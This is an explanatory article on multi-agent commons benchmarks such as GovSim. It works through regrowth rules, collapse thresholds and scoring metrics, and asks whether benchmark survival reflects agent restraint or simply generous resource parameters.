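# How regrowth rates, collapse thresholds and scarcity settings shape the results of commons benchmarks

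## How a simulated commons works and how it is scored

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, groundwater basin, grazing land or irrigation system, is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is gone for the others. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) distinguish the stock, the amount of the resource present at a given moment, from the flow that users can take out of it. The size of the flow depends on the stock. A fisher who lands an extra ton keeps the whole ton, but everyone on the lake bears the loss of the fish it would have bred. Standard game theory therefore predicts that self-interested users will run the resource down, which economists call the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by Garrett Hardin. Real communities sometimes avoid this, and many researchers have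 studied how.

A commons benchmark gives several AI agents a shared simulated resource and records whether the group sustains it or uses it up. In some benchmarks, language models control the agents by reading a description of the situation and answering in text. In others, the agents learn by reinforcement, starting with random actions and adjusting them over many episodes according to the reward they collect. In both cases, the agents harvest in each round, then a regrowth function turns the remaining stock into a new, usually larger stock for the next round.

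### The rules of GovSim

GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation) illustrates the loop well because its rules are few and simple. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced it for language-model agents in *Cooperate or Collapse*. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran its fishery and added new models and settings. A separate replication, *Reproducibility Study*, applied the framework to recent small open models such as Phi-4.

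Five agents, by default five copies of the same language model, share a lake that can hold at most 100 tons of fish, its carrying capacity (K). Each month every agent privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons, and the simulation carries out all five requests at once. If the requests add up to more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish ton by ton at random until the lake is empty. A moderator in the role of mayor then announces who caught what, and the agents talk in a group chat, where they can bargain, object or propose a quota. At the end of the month the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the collapse threshold, nobody can harvest again. A run lasts at most twelve months.

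The agents harvest before they discuss anything, so a group can collapse the fish stock with its first catch.

The fishery prompt gives each agent a name and a trade (John, a fisherman), the capacity of the lake, the doubling rule and a worked example in which the group catches 30 of 90 tons and the remaining 60 grow back to 100. Each ton earns a thousand dollars, and the stated goal is to optimise income "in the long run over many months". The prompt leaves out the collapse threshold of 5 tons and the horizon (the number of rounds in a run). An agent that reads only these rules therefore has no reason to plan to overfish in the last month, and no warning that a very small stock will fail to recover.

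Piatti and colleagues wrote two further versions with the same arithmetic. In the pasture version, shepherds share 100 hectares of grass, each flock eats one hectare a month, and the remaining grass doubles. In the pollution version, factory owners share a river, each pallet of widgets pollutes 1 per cent of the water, and the remaining clean water doubles. A scripted policy, which follows a fixed harvesting rule without reasoning, would do equally well in all three versions. If a language model does better as a fisherman than as a shepherd, the difference must therefore come from something other than the arithmetic.

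### The sustainability threshold

How much can the group take in a month without leaving itself worse off? Piatti and colleagues call the answer the sustainability threshold and define it as

f(t) = max { x : g · (h(t) − x) ≥ h(t) }

Here h(t) is the stock at the start of month t, x is the group's total catch, and g is the growth multiplier applied to the stock that remains after the catch. GovSim sets g to 2. The condition is then 2(h − x) ≥ h, which simplifies to x ≤ h/2, so the group may take up to half of the stock. A full lake holds 100 tons, which makes the limit 50 tons, or 10 tons for each of the five agents. If they catch that much, the remaining 50 tons double to 100, and the next month also starts with a full lake.

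The threshold rises and falls with the stock. Suppose each agent takes 12 tons from a full lake instead of 10. The group removes 60 tons, the remaining 40 grow to 80, and the threshold for the second month is 40 tons, or 8 each. If the agents keep taking 12 tons each, they leave 20, which grow to 40, and in the third month their requests exceed the remaining stock and empty the lake. Recovery is almost as quick if they stop in time. If nobody fishes, a lake with 5 tons left grows to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 tons, and is full again after five months.

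A group can stay within the threshold and still harvest little if the stock is low. At 20 tons the threshold is 10, so agents who together take 10 tons a month keep the lake at 20 tons indefinitely. The maximum sustainable yield is the largest harvest, over all possible stocks, that regrowth can replace every round. With capped multiplication it equals K(1 − 1/g), and a group reaches it by leaving K/g in the water. In GovSim, the maximum sustainable yield and the amount left in the water are both 50 tons.

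### Other ways for a resource to regrow

Capped doubling is the simplest rule in use, but other designers have chosen quite different ones. In *A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management*, Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues (2020) trained four valve controllers that draw on one water treatment plant. The plant starts with 0.5 units of water and gains a constant amount c at every step, whatever its level. An open valve passes 0.025 units per step, so four open valves draw 0.1. If c is 0.1 or more, the controllers cannot drain the plant. If c is smaller, keeping all four valves open eventually drains it, which ends the episode. Episodes otherwise run for up to 1,000 steps.

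*Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) uses the Ricker model, an exponential rule from fisheries science in which growth slows as the stock fills up. In this model, r is the growth rate and S is the level at which an unharvested stock settles. The paper restricts r to values between about 0.232 and 2.678 to keep the growth curve from becoming too skewed or unstable. Agents choose how much effort to put into fishing, not how many tons to catch. Up to a stock of twice S, the catch for a given effort is proportional to the stock, so the last fish in a depleted fishery have some protection. GovSim has no such protection, so an agent that asks for the last ton gets it.

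In the game of Perolat and colleagues, agents walk around a grid and collect apples. The chance that an apple regrows depends on how many apples remain within a radius of two squares. It is 0.1 per step with more than four apples nearby and 0.01 with one or two, so the average wait rises from 10 steps to 100. Each neighbourhood has its own collapse threshold, because once all its apples are gone the chance falls to zero and it stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

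The table lists these rules alongside the logistic function, the standard textbook model of growth in a limited space. In every row except the last, x is the stock left after the harvest.

| Regrowth rule | Next round's stock | Maximum sustainable yield |
|---|---|---|
| Capped multiplication (GovSim) | min(K, g·x) | K(1 − 1/g), with K/g left after harvest |
| Constant inflow (water plant) | x + c | c, at any stock |
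| Logistic growth | x + r·x·(1 − x/K) | rK/4, with K/2 left after harvest |
| Ricker form (fishery) | x·exp(r(1 − x/S)) | depends on r; at r = 1 about 0.33·S, with 0.43·S left after harvest |
| Spatial regrowth (apples) | each empty spot refills with probability 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 per step, for 0, 1–2, 3–4 or more than 4 apples nearby | no single formula; depends on the map and on which apples the agents leave |

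The logistic yield takes only a few lines to derive. The amount that a remaining stock x adds in one round is

y(x) = r·x·(1 − x/K) = r·x − r·x²/K

A harvest leaves the stock unchanged from round to round exactly when it equals y(x), so the largest sustainable harvest is the maximum of y. The slope of y, r − 2r·x/K, is positive below x = K/2 and negative above it, so the maximum is y(K/2) = r · (K/2) · (1/2) = rK/4. Homo Deus' *Tragedy of the Commons*, a teaching simulation, gives the same result. Growth peaks at K/2 because a sparse stock has too few parents and a crowded one has too little room.

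Regrowth never exceeds rK/4, so if a group takes a fixed amount above that each round, the stock falls every round until it is gone. A group that takes exactly rK/4 is safe only while at least half the capacity, K/2, remains after each harvest. If one bad round leaves less than that, regrowth drops below rK/4 and the same harvest is too large in every later round.

The choice of growth function is easy to overlook because different functions can behave alike when the stock is low. In lakes with a capacity of 100 tons, GovSim's rule, a logistic function with r = 1 and a Ricker function with r of about 0.69 all roughly double a nearly empty stock each month. Their maximum sustainable yields, however, are 50, 25 and about 21 tons a month. GovSim's stock keeps doubling until it reaches capacity, while the growth rate in the other two lakes falls as the stock rises. Five agents who each take 10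 tons a month from a full GovSim lake harvest its maximum sustainable yield. On the logistic lake, the same catch leaves 50 tons, which grow to 75, then 25 tons, which grow to about 44, and the agents run out of fish in the third month. Experiments are needed to show whether agents adapt to such a difference.

### The scores

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number can track the state of a group whose members' interests partly conflict, and they described outcomes with four measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, which falls when agents collect rewards early and then run out. Peace is based on the number of steps agents spend in play, since agents can knock one another out for 25 steps. GovSim also uses several measures, but the set is somewhat different.

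Survival time is the number of months the stock stays above the collapse threshold, counting the month in which it collapses. A group that empties the lake in the first month therefore has a survival time of 1, and a group that empties it in the twelfth month gets the full 12. The measure does not reflect the condition of the lake in between. A stock that hovers at 8 tons gets the same survival time as a full one, and agents who catch nothing for a year get a perfect result.

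The survival rate is the share of runs that last the full horizon. It counts a run that nearly lasts the same as one that collapses early, and it is coarse when there are few runs. Piatti and colleagues repeated each setting five times, so each run changes the rate by 20 percentage points. Curvo and colleagues used three runs per model to check the original claims, so each run changes it by 33 points.

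Gain is what an agent harvests over the whole run. The published tables give the average per agent, with a stated maximum of 120 tons, which is 10 tons a month for twelve months. An immediate collapse still yields 20 tons each, because five agents have divided a full lake of 100 tons. Gain is measured in units of one particular resource, and a figure from a lake that doubles cannot be compared with one from a lake that triples. Gain also helps check the data. Curvo and colleagues list average gains of up to 32.7 tons for runs that ended in the first month, which is more than the lake can supply to five agents, so that column needs some caution.

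Efficiency puts the group's catch in relation to what the resource could have given:

u = 1 − max(0, T·f(0) − total catch) / (T·f(0))

T is the horizon and f(0) the threshold of the full lake, so the denominator is 12 × 50 = 600 tons. This is slightly below the true maximum. A group that took 50 tons a month for eleven months and then cleared the lake in the twelfth would land 650 tons, but the formula ignores the surplus. A larger problem is that efficiency can give cautious fishing and collapse the same score. Five agents who each catch 5 tons a month for a year land 300 tons, score 50 per cent and end with a full lake. If they instead catch 10 tons each a month for four months and strip the lake in the fifth, they land the same total and get the same score, but the lake is empty. Perolat and colleagues define efficiency as the raw reward that the group collects per time step and do not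 compare it with a maximum.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, computed on the agents' total gains R:

e = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n · Σᵢ Rᵢ)

The double sum runs over all pairs of the n agents. Equal gains produce a score of 1, which the tables print as 100. With five agents, the lowest possible score is 0.2, which occurs when one agent takes everything. The score depends only on how the gains are divided, so agents who destroy the fishery still score 100 if their gains are equal.

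Over-usage, the least settled of the six, is meant to capture how often agents take too much. Piatti and colleagues define it as the percentage of actions that exceed the sustainability threshold. Their formula counts the harvests in which one agent's catch exceeds f(t), then divides by the number of agents times the months survived. Taken literally, the formula compares an individual catch with the limit for the whole group. On a full lake the limit is 50 tons, so five agents who take 20 tons each destroy the fishery in a month but record no over-usage. Measured against a per-agent share of 10 tons, the same harvests would score 100 percent.

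The published figures do not match the literal reading. In the fishery table of Curvo and colleagues, one row has all five agents taking exactly 20 tons in their only month and an over-usage of 100, which implies a per-agent share. Piatti and colleagues' own table has a row with the same pattern, 20 tons each and perfect equality, but its over-usage is 59.72, which fits neither reading. Another row in that table shows one month of survival and an over-usage of 35.71 with no variation across runs, although five harvests can only produce multiples of 20 per cent. Since 35.71 per cent is five fourteenths, the count may have included logged actions other than harvests. Over-usage values from the two papers are therefore not comparable. Even within one table, the score counts only whether an agent exceeded its share, so with a share of 10 tons, a catch of 11 tons counts the same as a catch of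 60.

### Restrained agents or an easy resource

All six scores describe what happened to a group and a resource together, so the same policy can score very differently at a different growth rate. For example, five agents might be scripted to take 15 tons each every month, regardless of the stock. In GovSim, they take 75 tons from the full lake in the first month, the remaining 25 double to 50, and they take all 50 in the second month. Their survival time is 2 and their efficiency is about 21 per cent. If the growth multiplier rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the remaining 25 tons grow back to 100 every month. The same five agents then last the full year with 100 per cent efficiency, perfect equality and no over-usage on either reading of that score.

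The agents want 75 tons a month in both lakes. The maximum sustainable yield is 50 tons in the first lake and 75 in the second, so the demand-to-yield ratio (what the group wants per round divided by what regrowth can replace) falls from 1.5 to 1. In the second lake, the agents get the same scores, except on gain, as a group that faced the first lake, worked out the threshold and limited itself to 10 tons each. A benchmark result that a group sustained its commons therefore doesn't show on its own whether the agents held back or the resource regrew fast enough that they never had to.

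## The case that the parameters decide the outcome

The 15-ton agents behaved the same way in two lakes, ruining one and sustaining the other. The argument that the designer's parameters decide a commons benchmark's results generalises this example, and a little algebra makes the argument exact for GovSim's growth rule.

Suppose a group takes H tons every month from a lake with capacity K. A full lake keeps K − H tons, which grow to g(K − H). The lake fills up again only if that amount is at least K, which means

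g ≥ K / (K − H)

Every fixed catch therefore has a break-even growth multiplier, which is just high enough to refill the lake each month. Five agents who take 10 tons each remove 50 of the lake's 100 tons, so their break-even multiplier is 2, which is GovSim's setting. With a multiplier of 1.5, the 50 tons they leave grow to only 75. They take another 50, the remaining 25 grow to 37.5, and in the third month they empty the lake by requesting 50 again. The break-even multiplier is 4 if each agent takes 15 tons and 20 if each takes 19.

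Designers choose g, and several have reused the value from earlier work. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion between agents from GovSim but keeps its growth rule, capacity, collapse threshold and horizon. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares groups of equals with groups in which some agents hold more power. Four agents share a pool of 120 dollars, and the money they leave doubles each round, so the group can take 60 dollars a round, or 15 per agent, without shrinking the pool.

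*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) instead draws the multiplier at random between 1 and 3 in every cycle, after the agents have harvested. If a group always takes half the pool's capacity, a full pool refills only when the draw is at least 2, and half of all draws fall below that. Draws above 2 do not compensate, because the pool cannot grow past its capacity. A draw close to 1 leaves the pool about half full, and the next harvest takes nearly all of it. Two groups with the same harvesting habits can get opposite results in the same benchmark, depending on the draws.

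### How a small excess grows

The break-even multiplier tells us whether a fixed catch is sustainable, but not how long an unsustainable one lasts. Let the group take a fraction e more than the maximum sustainable yield every month, so that H = (1 + e)·K(1 − 1/g). (This e is unrelated to the equality score.)

Some stock level L would be just large enough to withstand this catch. It satisfies g(L − H) = L, which gives L = gH/(g − 1) = (1 + e)K. That is more than the lake can hold, so the stock is always short of L. At the start the gap is eK. After one round the stock is g(h − H), while L equals g(L − H), so the gap has grown from L − h to g(L − h). It is multiplied by g in every round, and after t rounds the stock is

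h(t) = K(1 + e − e·g^t)

The stock reaches zero when g^t = (1 + e)/e, or

t = ln((1 + e)/e) / ln g

Rounding t up gives the month in which the group empties the lake.

At g = 2, if four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 11, the total catch is 51 tons instead of 50 and e is 0.02. The months then begin with 100, 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38 tons, so in month six the agents ask for more than the lake holds. With a total catch of 55 tons, e is 0.1, the months begin with 100, 90, 70 and 30 tons, and the agents empty the lake in month four.

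At g = 1.1 the maximum sustainable yield is about 9.1 tons. A group that takes 10 tons a month, or 2 per agent, exceeds it by 10 per cent, the same relative excess as the 55-ton catch. Yet after twelve months the lake still holds 100·(1.1 − 0.1·1.1¹²), or about 79 tons, and the group scores full survival time, 100 per cent efficiency and perfect equality. Only over-usage, if measured against a per-agent share, would show that every harvest was too large. If the run continued, the stock would fall below 5 tons in month 25.

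The table extends the calculation to other multipliers, with a lake capacity of 100 tons and a collapse threshold of 5 tons. A run scores twelve months if more than 5 tons remain when the twelfth month begins.

| Growth multiplier g | Maximum sustainable yield (tons a month) | Month of collapse if the group takes 10% more | Largest constant excess that still scores twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
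| 1.05 | 4.8 | 49 | 134% |
| 1.1 | 9.1 | 25 | 51% |
| 1.2 | 16.7 | 13 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 33.3 | 6 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 | 66.7 | 3 | 0.0005% |

Faster regrowth allows a larger catch in tons, but overfishing by a given percentage causes collapse sooner because the shortfall in the stock grows at the same rate as the fish. Whether a high growth multiplier (g) makes a benchmark easier therefore depends on how agents choose their catch. Agents who want a fixed number of tons do better in a lake that regrows quickly, while those who aim for the sustainability threshold and exceed it by a few per cent every month last longer in one that regrows slowly. At g = 1.1, a group can overfish by half for a year and get the same survival score as a group that never overfishes, whereas at g = 2, an excess of one ton ends the run halfway through.

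Doubling every month is also very fast. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, an online economics lecture, uses an illustrative growth rate of 0.5 per year, at which even a sparse stock grows by at most half in a year. That is equivalent to a monthly multiplier of about 1.034. Under GovSim's capped rule, a 100-ton lake with that multiplier could sustain a catch of about 3.3 tons a month. Five agents who each took one ton, the smallest nonzero catch GovSim allows, would exceed that by about 50 per cent. About 75 tons would still remain after a year, and the run would count as a success.

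A quota set at the maximum sustainable yield has no margin for error. If the agents in GovSim take 51 tons in the first month and 50 in every later month, the second month begins with 98 tons instead of 100. This shortfall doubles every month, and the group empties the lake in month seven. Taking 48 tons in the second month would restore the stock to 100 tons, but a fixed quota doesn't allow that adjustment.

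A quota of rK/4 is just as fragile under logistic growth. A QuantEcon lecture simulates this quota with growth that also varies at random each year, and several of the simulated fisheries collapse within 100 years. Under a policy that reduces the catch as the stock shrinks, the fisheries recover from bad years. The lecture cites the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the cod off Newfoundland in 1992 as historical examples of collapse under management by maximum sustainable yield.

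### What maximum effort does to a fishery

A fixed quota simplifies the algebra, but it is only one way agents might harvest. Danassis and colleagues did a similar calculation for the greediest behaviour their fishery allows, in which every agent fishes at maximum effort in every step. They point out that short-sighted agents would do this, because no agent gains by fishing less when only the current step counts. The outcome under this behaviour depends only on S, the unharvested stock level, once the growth rate and number of agents are fixed, and it changes at two values of S.

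The limit of sustainable harvesting is

S = exp(r)·N·E / (2(exp(r) − 1))

where r is the growth rate, N the number of agents and E the maximum effort of each. If S is above this limit, the agents cannot destroy the stock, however hard they fish. The proof follows a stock that is already close to zero:

1. Total effort is N·E, and the catch is proportional to the stock, so the agents remove the share a = N·E/(2S) in every step.
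2. They leave the share b = 1 − a. By the Ricker rule, a stock s becomes b·s·exp(r(1 − b·s/S)) in the next step.
3. When s is very small, the term b·s/S is close to zero, and the stock is multiplied by about b·exp(r) per step.
4. A nearly exhausted stock therefore recovers if b·exp(r) > 1. Inserting b = 1 − N·E/(2S) and solving for S gives the limit.

The proof assumes that the stock starts at S and never exceeds 2S, which holds for the growth rates the paper allows.

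The limit of immediate depletion is

S = N·E / 2

Maximum effort destroys the resource in a single step if the share the agents take, N·E/(2S), is at least 1, which is true exactly when S is at most N·E/2. The growth rate does not affect this threshold because the agents catch the last fish before any growth takes place.

With r = 1 and E = 1, the limits on S are about 0.79 and 0.5 times the number of agents. If eight agents all fish at maximum effort, the fishery survives indefinitely when S is above about 6.3 and is empty after the first step when S is 4 or less.

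Between the limits, maximum effort destroys the stock gradually. If S is at 70 per cent of the limit of sustainable harvesting, eight agents at maximum effort push the stock below the paper's cut-off of 0.0001 in eight steps. At 90 per cent, they take nearly 50 steps. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so a fishery could survive a full episode of maximum effort only if S were within about 1 per cent of the limit.

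Danassis and colleagues used these results to set the difficulty of their own experiments. They expressed S as a multiple of the sustainable harvesting limit and tested multiples from 0.2 to 1.2, so readers can tell which fisheries would have survived without any restraint. GovSim's published scores don't include such a scale, but the break-even multiplier would provide one for any fixed catch.

### Forest, pasture and desert

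The sustainable foraging problem, a test environment in which agents must gather resources to stay alive, has forest, desert and pasture versions. *Online Learning of Temporal Dependencies for the Sustainable Foraging Problem* (Payne, Aishwaryaprajna and Lewis, 2024) describes two strategies. A greedy agent gathers in every step, and a moderate agent gathers only when its energy is low. Both survive indefinitely in a forest, and neither does in a desert. In a pasture, the resource lasts if the agents are moderate but runs out if they are greedy.

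A small change in the growth factor would turn the pasture into a forest or a desert. Each agent starts with 500 units of resource, which grow by a factor of 1.005 per step, adding 2.5 units. An agent uses 2 units of energy per step and can gather at most 5, so regrowth covers its needs but not its maximum harvest. With a growth factor of 1.02, the pasture would be a forest, because the stock would add 10 units per step, twice the maximum harvest. At 1.003, it would be a desert, because the stock would add 1.5 units per step, less than an agent needs to live.

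Payne and colleagues ran both strategies as scripted baselines, one agent at a time, with 30 runs of 1,000 steps for each. The moderate agent, which gathered whenever its energy fell below 50, sustained the resource. The greedy agent exhausted it and starved. By the fixed-quota arithmetic, a catch of 5 units per step uses up the 500 units in about 140 steps. By then the greedy agent has stored enough energy to live about 250 more, so it dies at around step 400 and would have counted as a survivor if the run had stopped at step 300.

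The type of environment can also change during a run. Ten agents in a pasture of 5,000 units need 20 units per step and can gather 50, while regrowth supplies 25. If six of them died while the stock was still intact, the remaining four could gather at most 20, which is less than regrowth, and the pasture would become a forest. Payne and colleagues mention that deaths, births or migration can cause such transitions.

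The forest corresponds to a fishery above the limit of sustainable harvesting, and the pasture to one that greed would ruin but restraint can sustain. The desert fits less well with a fishery below the limit of immediate depletion. Foragers in a desert die whatever they do, because they have to eat. Fishers below that limit lose the stock at once if they all use maximum effort, but they can choose to fish less.

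### How much room the parameters leave for the agents

Every strategy leads to survival in a forest and to collapse in a desert, so neither result is evidence about the agents. The same is true of survival above the limit of sustainable harvesting in the fishery. The argument is correct about these cases, and it is a mistake to report such benchmark results as evidence of cooperation or greed.

The argument also implies that the agents matter somewhere between the extremes. In the model of Danassis and colleagues, this middle band lies between the limit of immediate depletion and the limit of sustainable harvesting, and the first is 1 − exp(−r) times the second, where r is the growth rate. At r = 1, the rate in most of their experiments, the band runs from about 0.63 to 1 times the sustainable limit. Within it, maximum effort destroys the resource, but not in a single step, so agents who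 notice falling catches have some time to ease off. The band narrows as growth gets faster, starting at 0.21 times the sustainable limit at the lowest growth rate the paper allows and at 0.93 times at the highest.

These figures understate the influence of the agents. According to the paper, sustaining the resource "does not become impossible" below the limit of immediate depletion. The proof of the limit of sustainable harvesting also works for partial effort. If the agents fish at a constant fraction f of their maximum, f·E replaces E, and the stock survives whenever S is greater than f times that limit. At r = 1, a fishery at half the limit of sustainable harvesting is below the limit of immediate depletion, yet it can support any constant effort of less than half the maximum. Learning agents in groups of two to eight lasted for most or all of the 500 steps in such fisheries. Survival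 there is better evidence of restraint than survival inside the band, because a single step of maximum effort by everyone would have ended the episode. Collapse is weaker evidence of greed, since learning agents try actions at random and one bad trial can deplete the stock.

Agents also affect the size of the catch above the limit of sustainable harvesting. With r = 1 and S 1 per cent above the limit, agents at maximum effort keep the stock at less than 5 per cent of its unharvested level. They catch about 0.03·S per step, while the same fishery could yield about 0.33·S. At 20 per cent above the limit, they catch about 0.28·S. The resource survives in both cases, so a survival score does not measure how much catch the agents lost by fishing too hard.

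In GovSim, the argument does not apply to groups that catch all the fish, because no growth rate can restore an empty lake. The break-even multiplier K/(K − H) grows without bound as the catch H approaches the lake's capacity K, and at H = K there is none. Four of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested, including Llama-3-8B and Claude-3 Haiku, had an average survival time of one month and an average gain of 20 tons per agent. Their groups had taken all 100 tons in the first harvest. The choice of doubling therefore cannot explain their failure, but it could explain the failure of a group that took 60 or 70 tons, which would have been sustainable at multipliers of 2.5 and about 3.3 respectively.

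These calculations all assume that agents behave the same way when the resource changes. A scripted policy's behaviour is fixed by design. But the GovSim prompt states that the fish double, and a language model might harvest less if the prompt described slower growth. The same model could then sustain the lake at both g = 1.5 and g = 2, and the growth rate would no longer decide the outcome.

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015), in *The social and ecological determinants of common pool resource sustainability*, analysed a game in which the current stock depends on what the players extracted in the previous period. In their model, a high enough regrowth rate removes the dilemma, because self-interested players then preserve the resource indefinitely. At lower rates they deplete it. Their laboratory experiments with people suggest that favourable ecological conditions are necessary for good management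 but do not guarantee it. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov also measured beforehand how willing each participant was to follow a costly rule. Grouping people with others of the same type helped them to manage the resource, according to the working-paper version (Kimbrough and Vostroknutov, 2013).

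## The case that outcomes reveal the agents

Kimbrough and Vostroknutov changed how well people managed a resource by changing whom they grouped together. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues make a similar comparison with language models. They give every model the same resource and the same instructions, worded to avoid pushing agents towards cooperation or greed. If one model's group keeps the lake stocked for a year and another's empties it in a month, the growth rate cannot explain the difference, because it was 2 in both runs, so on this view the difference must come from the agents.

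### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues report testing fifteen models, although their tables list sixteen, ranging from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4o. Each model played all five agents in the fishery, pasture and pollution scenarios, with five runs of each, so its overall survival rate is based on 15 runs. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero, so repeated runs varied less than independent trials would have.

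| Model | Fishery: survival rate | Pasture: survival rate | Pollution: survival rate | All 15 runs | Average survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 40% | 53.3% | 9.3 |
| Claude-3 Opus | 60% | 80% | 0% | 46.7% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 100% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 40% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | 3.9 |
| Eleven other models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

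Seven of the eleven models in the last row, including Llama-3-70B and all three Llama-2 models, took the whole resource in the first month of every run. In each of these 105 runs, agents gained an average of 20 units, and no growth rate could have prevented the collapse.

Some of the other groups came close to doing the same. Claude-3 Sonnet's fishing groups always lasted two months and landed 21.56 tons per agent, or about 108 tons in total. If they caught x tons in the first month, and the remaining fish doubled and were all caught in the second, their total was x + 2(100 − x) = 200 − x. Their first catch was therefore about 92 tons, and the fish would have had to multiply about 13-fold each month to sustain it. GPT-4-turbo's shepherds also lasted two months in every run, and the same calculation puts their first harvest at about 84 hectares. The grass would have had to grow more than sixfold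 each month to sustain that.

These results separate models that sometimes sustained a resource from models that never did, but they are much weaker evidence for ranking the top models. GPT-4o, Claude-3 Opus and GPT-4-turbo survived 8, 7 and 6 of their 15 runs, and the confidence intervals for their survival times overlap.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues changed one agent but not the resource. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish sustainable habits before a newcomer joined, prompted to make money and not to care whether any fish remained. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent and the average survival time from 9.3 to 6.6 months. All five fishing groups still lasted the year, but no group in the other two scenarios did. In one fishery run, the newcomer took a large catch in the fourth month, then caught less in later months after talking with the others.

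### Three stories with the same arithmetic

The same model could get very different results in the three scenarios, although only the wording changed. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery in every run and the pasture in none. Claude-3 Opus did better in the pasture than in the fishery, and in the pollution scenario it used up all the clean water in the first month of every run.

This is strong evidence that the parameters alone do not decide the outcome. But it is also a reason not to treat survival rate as a measure of how cooperative a model is, since GPT-4-turbo would then count as cooperative in the fishery but greedy in the pasture. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it has one variable, while the other scenarios have two, such as grass and sheep. That explanation fits the results for most of the models, but not for Claude-3 Opus.

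### What the models could work out

To find out why groups failed, Piatti and colleagues gave each model four short tests in each scenario. Each test had 150 problems with varying stock levels, and the model answered them alone:

- **Dynamics:** if each of the five agents takes a given amount, how much of the resource will there be next month?
- **Limit, with a hint:** if all agents take the same amount, what is the most each can take without shrinking next month's stock?
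- **Limit, without the hint:** the same problem, but the model has to assume for itself what the others will take.
- **Choice:** how much would you take this month? Any answer within the sustainable limit counts as correct.

On all four tests, models with higher scores tended to survive longer in the game. In linear fits, scores on the dynamics test account for 69 per cent of the variation in survival time between models. Scores on the limit test account for 76 per cent with a hint and 82 per cent without it, and scores on the choice test account for 92 per cent.

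The 92 per cent figure is less informative than it looks because the choice test uses almost the same prompt as the harvest decision in the game. The correlation mainly shows that models which choose too large a catch in the test also do so in a run. The other correlations are hard to interpret because stronger models tend to do better at most tasks, so many tests of arithmetic or reading might have predicted survival.

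Results for individual models are more revealing. The table lists three models' percentages of correct answers alongside their survival times in the full game.

| Model and scenario | Dynamics | Limit, with hint | Limit, without hint | Choice | Survival time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, fishery | 16 | 100 | 76 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pasture | 76 | 97 | 65 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3-70B, pollution | 12 | 97 | 97 | 3 | 1.0 |
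| Claude-3 Opus, fishery | 50 | 98 | 71 | 35 | 9.6 |
| Claude-3 Opus, pasture | 55 | 100 | 94 | 13 | 10.2 |
| Claude-3 Opus, pollution | 11 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o, fishery | 74 | 97 | 100 | 53 | 12.0 |
| GPT-4o, pasture | 75 | 86 | 93 | 27 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4o, pollution | 95 | 76 | 73 | 9 | 9.2 |

Piatti and colleagues conclude that most models failed because they could not simulate the long-term effects of greedy actions. Llama-3-70B in the pasture does not fit that explanation well. It usually predicted next month's grass correctly and almost always found the limit when asked for it, but it never gave a sustainable answer when asked how many flocks it would bring. It could calculate the limit, but apparently either did not do so or did not act on the result when choosing the number of flocks.

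The dynamics scores in the pollution scenario should be read with some caution, because the question asks how polluted the river will be, while the scoring formula gives the percentage of clean water. A model that answered the question literally would have lost marks, which may explain some of the low scores there.

### What discussion added

GPT-4o chose a sustainable level of production in only 9 per cent of the pollution problems, yet its groups lasted more than nine months on average. Discussion among the agents may explain the difference. Piatti and colleagues reran the game without the group chat for the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent. Over-usage rose by about 22 percentage points, and survival time fell by about one month on average. The drop in survival time was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.11), nor were the drops in gain and efficiency.

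The average hides opposite effects in different scenarios. In the fishery, no model's survival time fell without discussion, and Qwen-110B's rose from 6.6 to 10.2 months. GPT-4o still lasted the full year in every run, though about 32 per cent of its harvests counted as over-usage. In the other scenarios, some groups collapsed much sooner without discussion. GPT-4o's survival time fell from 9.2 to 2.4 months in the pollution scenario, and Claude-3 Opus's fell from 10.2 to 2.3 months in the pasture.

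These are mostly cases in which the model rarely chose a sustainable amount on its own. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainability threshold. In one fishery run, for example, after the agents had caught 49 tons between them, one proposed a joint limit of 40 tons for the following months. Discussion can therefore turn one agent's calculation into a number that all five remember. It also makes some groups more cautious than they need to be. GPT-4o's fishing groups caught an average of 71 tons per agent over the year, out of a possible 120.

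Discussion played no part in the worst failures, because the first harvest comes before the first conversation.

### Lack of restraint or lack of calculation

Piatti and colleagues tested whether the failing models were pursuing larger harvests or had failed to work out the sustainable limit. They added one line to each agent's memory, warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, which is 10 tons each on a full lake. They call this universalization, after the idea in moral philosophy of judging an action by what would happen if everybody did it.

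The line added about four months to the average survival time and 29 units to the average gain per agent. These averages leave out GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o in the fishery, because they already survived every run. They also leave out Claude-3 Opus, which Piatti and colleagues did not test because of the cost.

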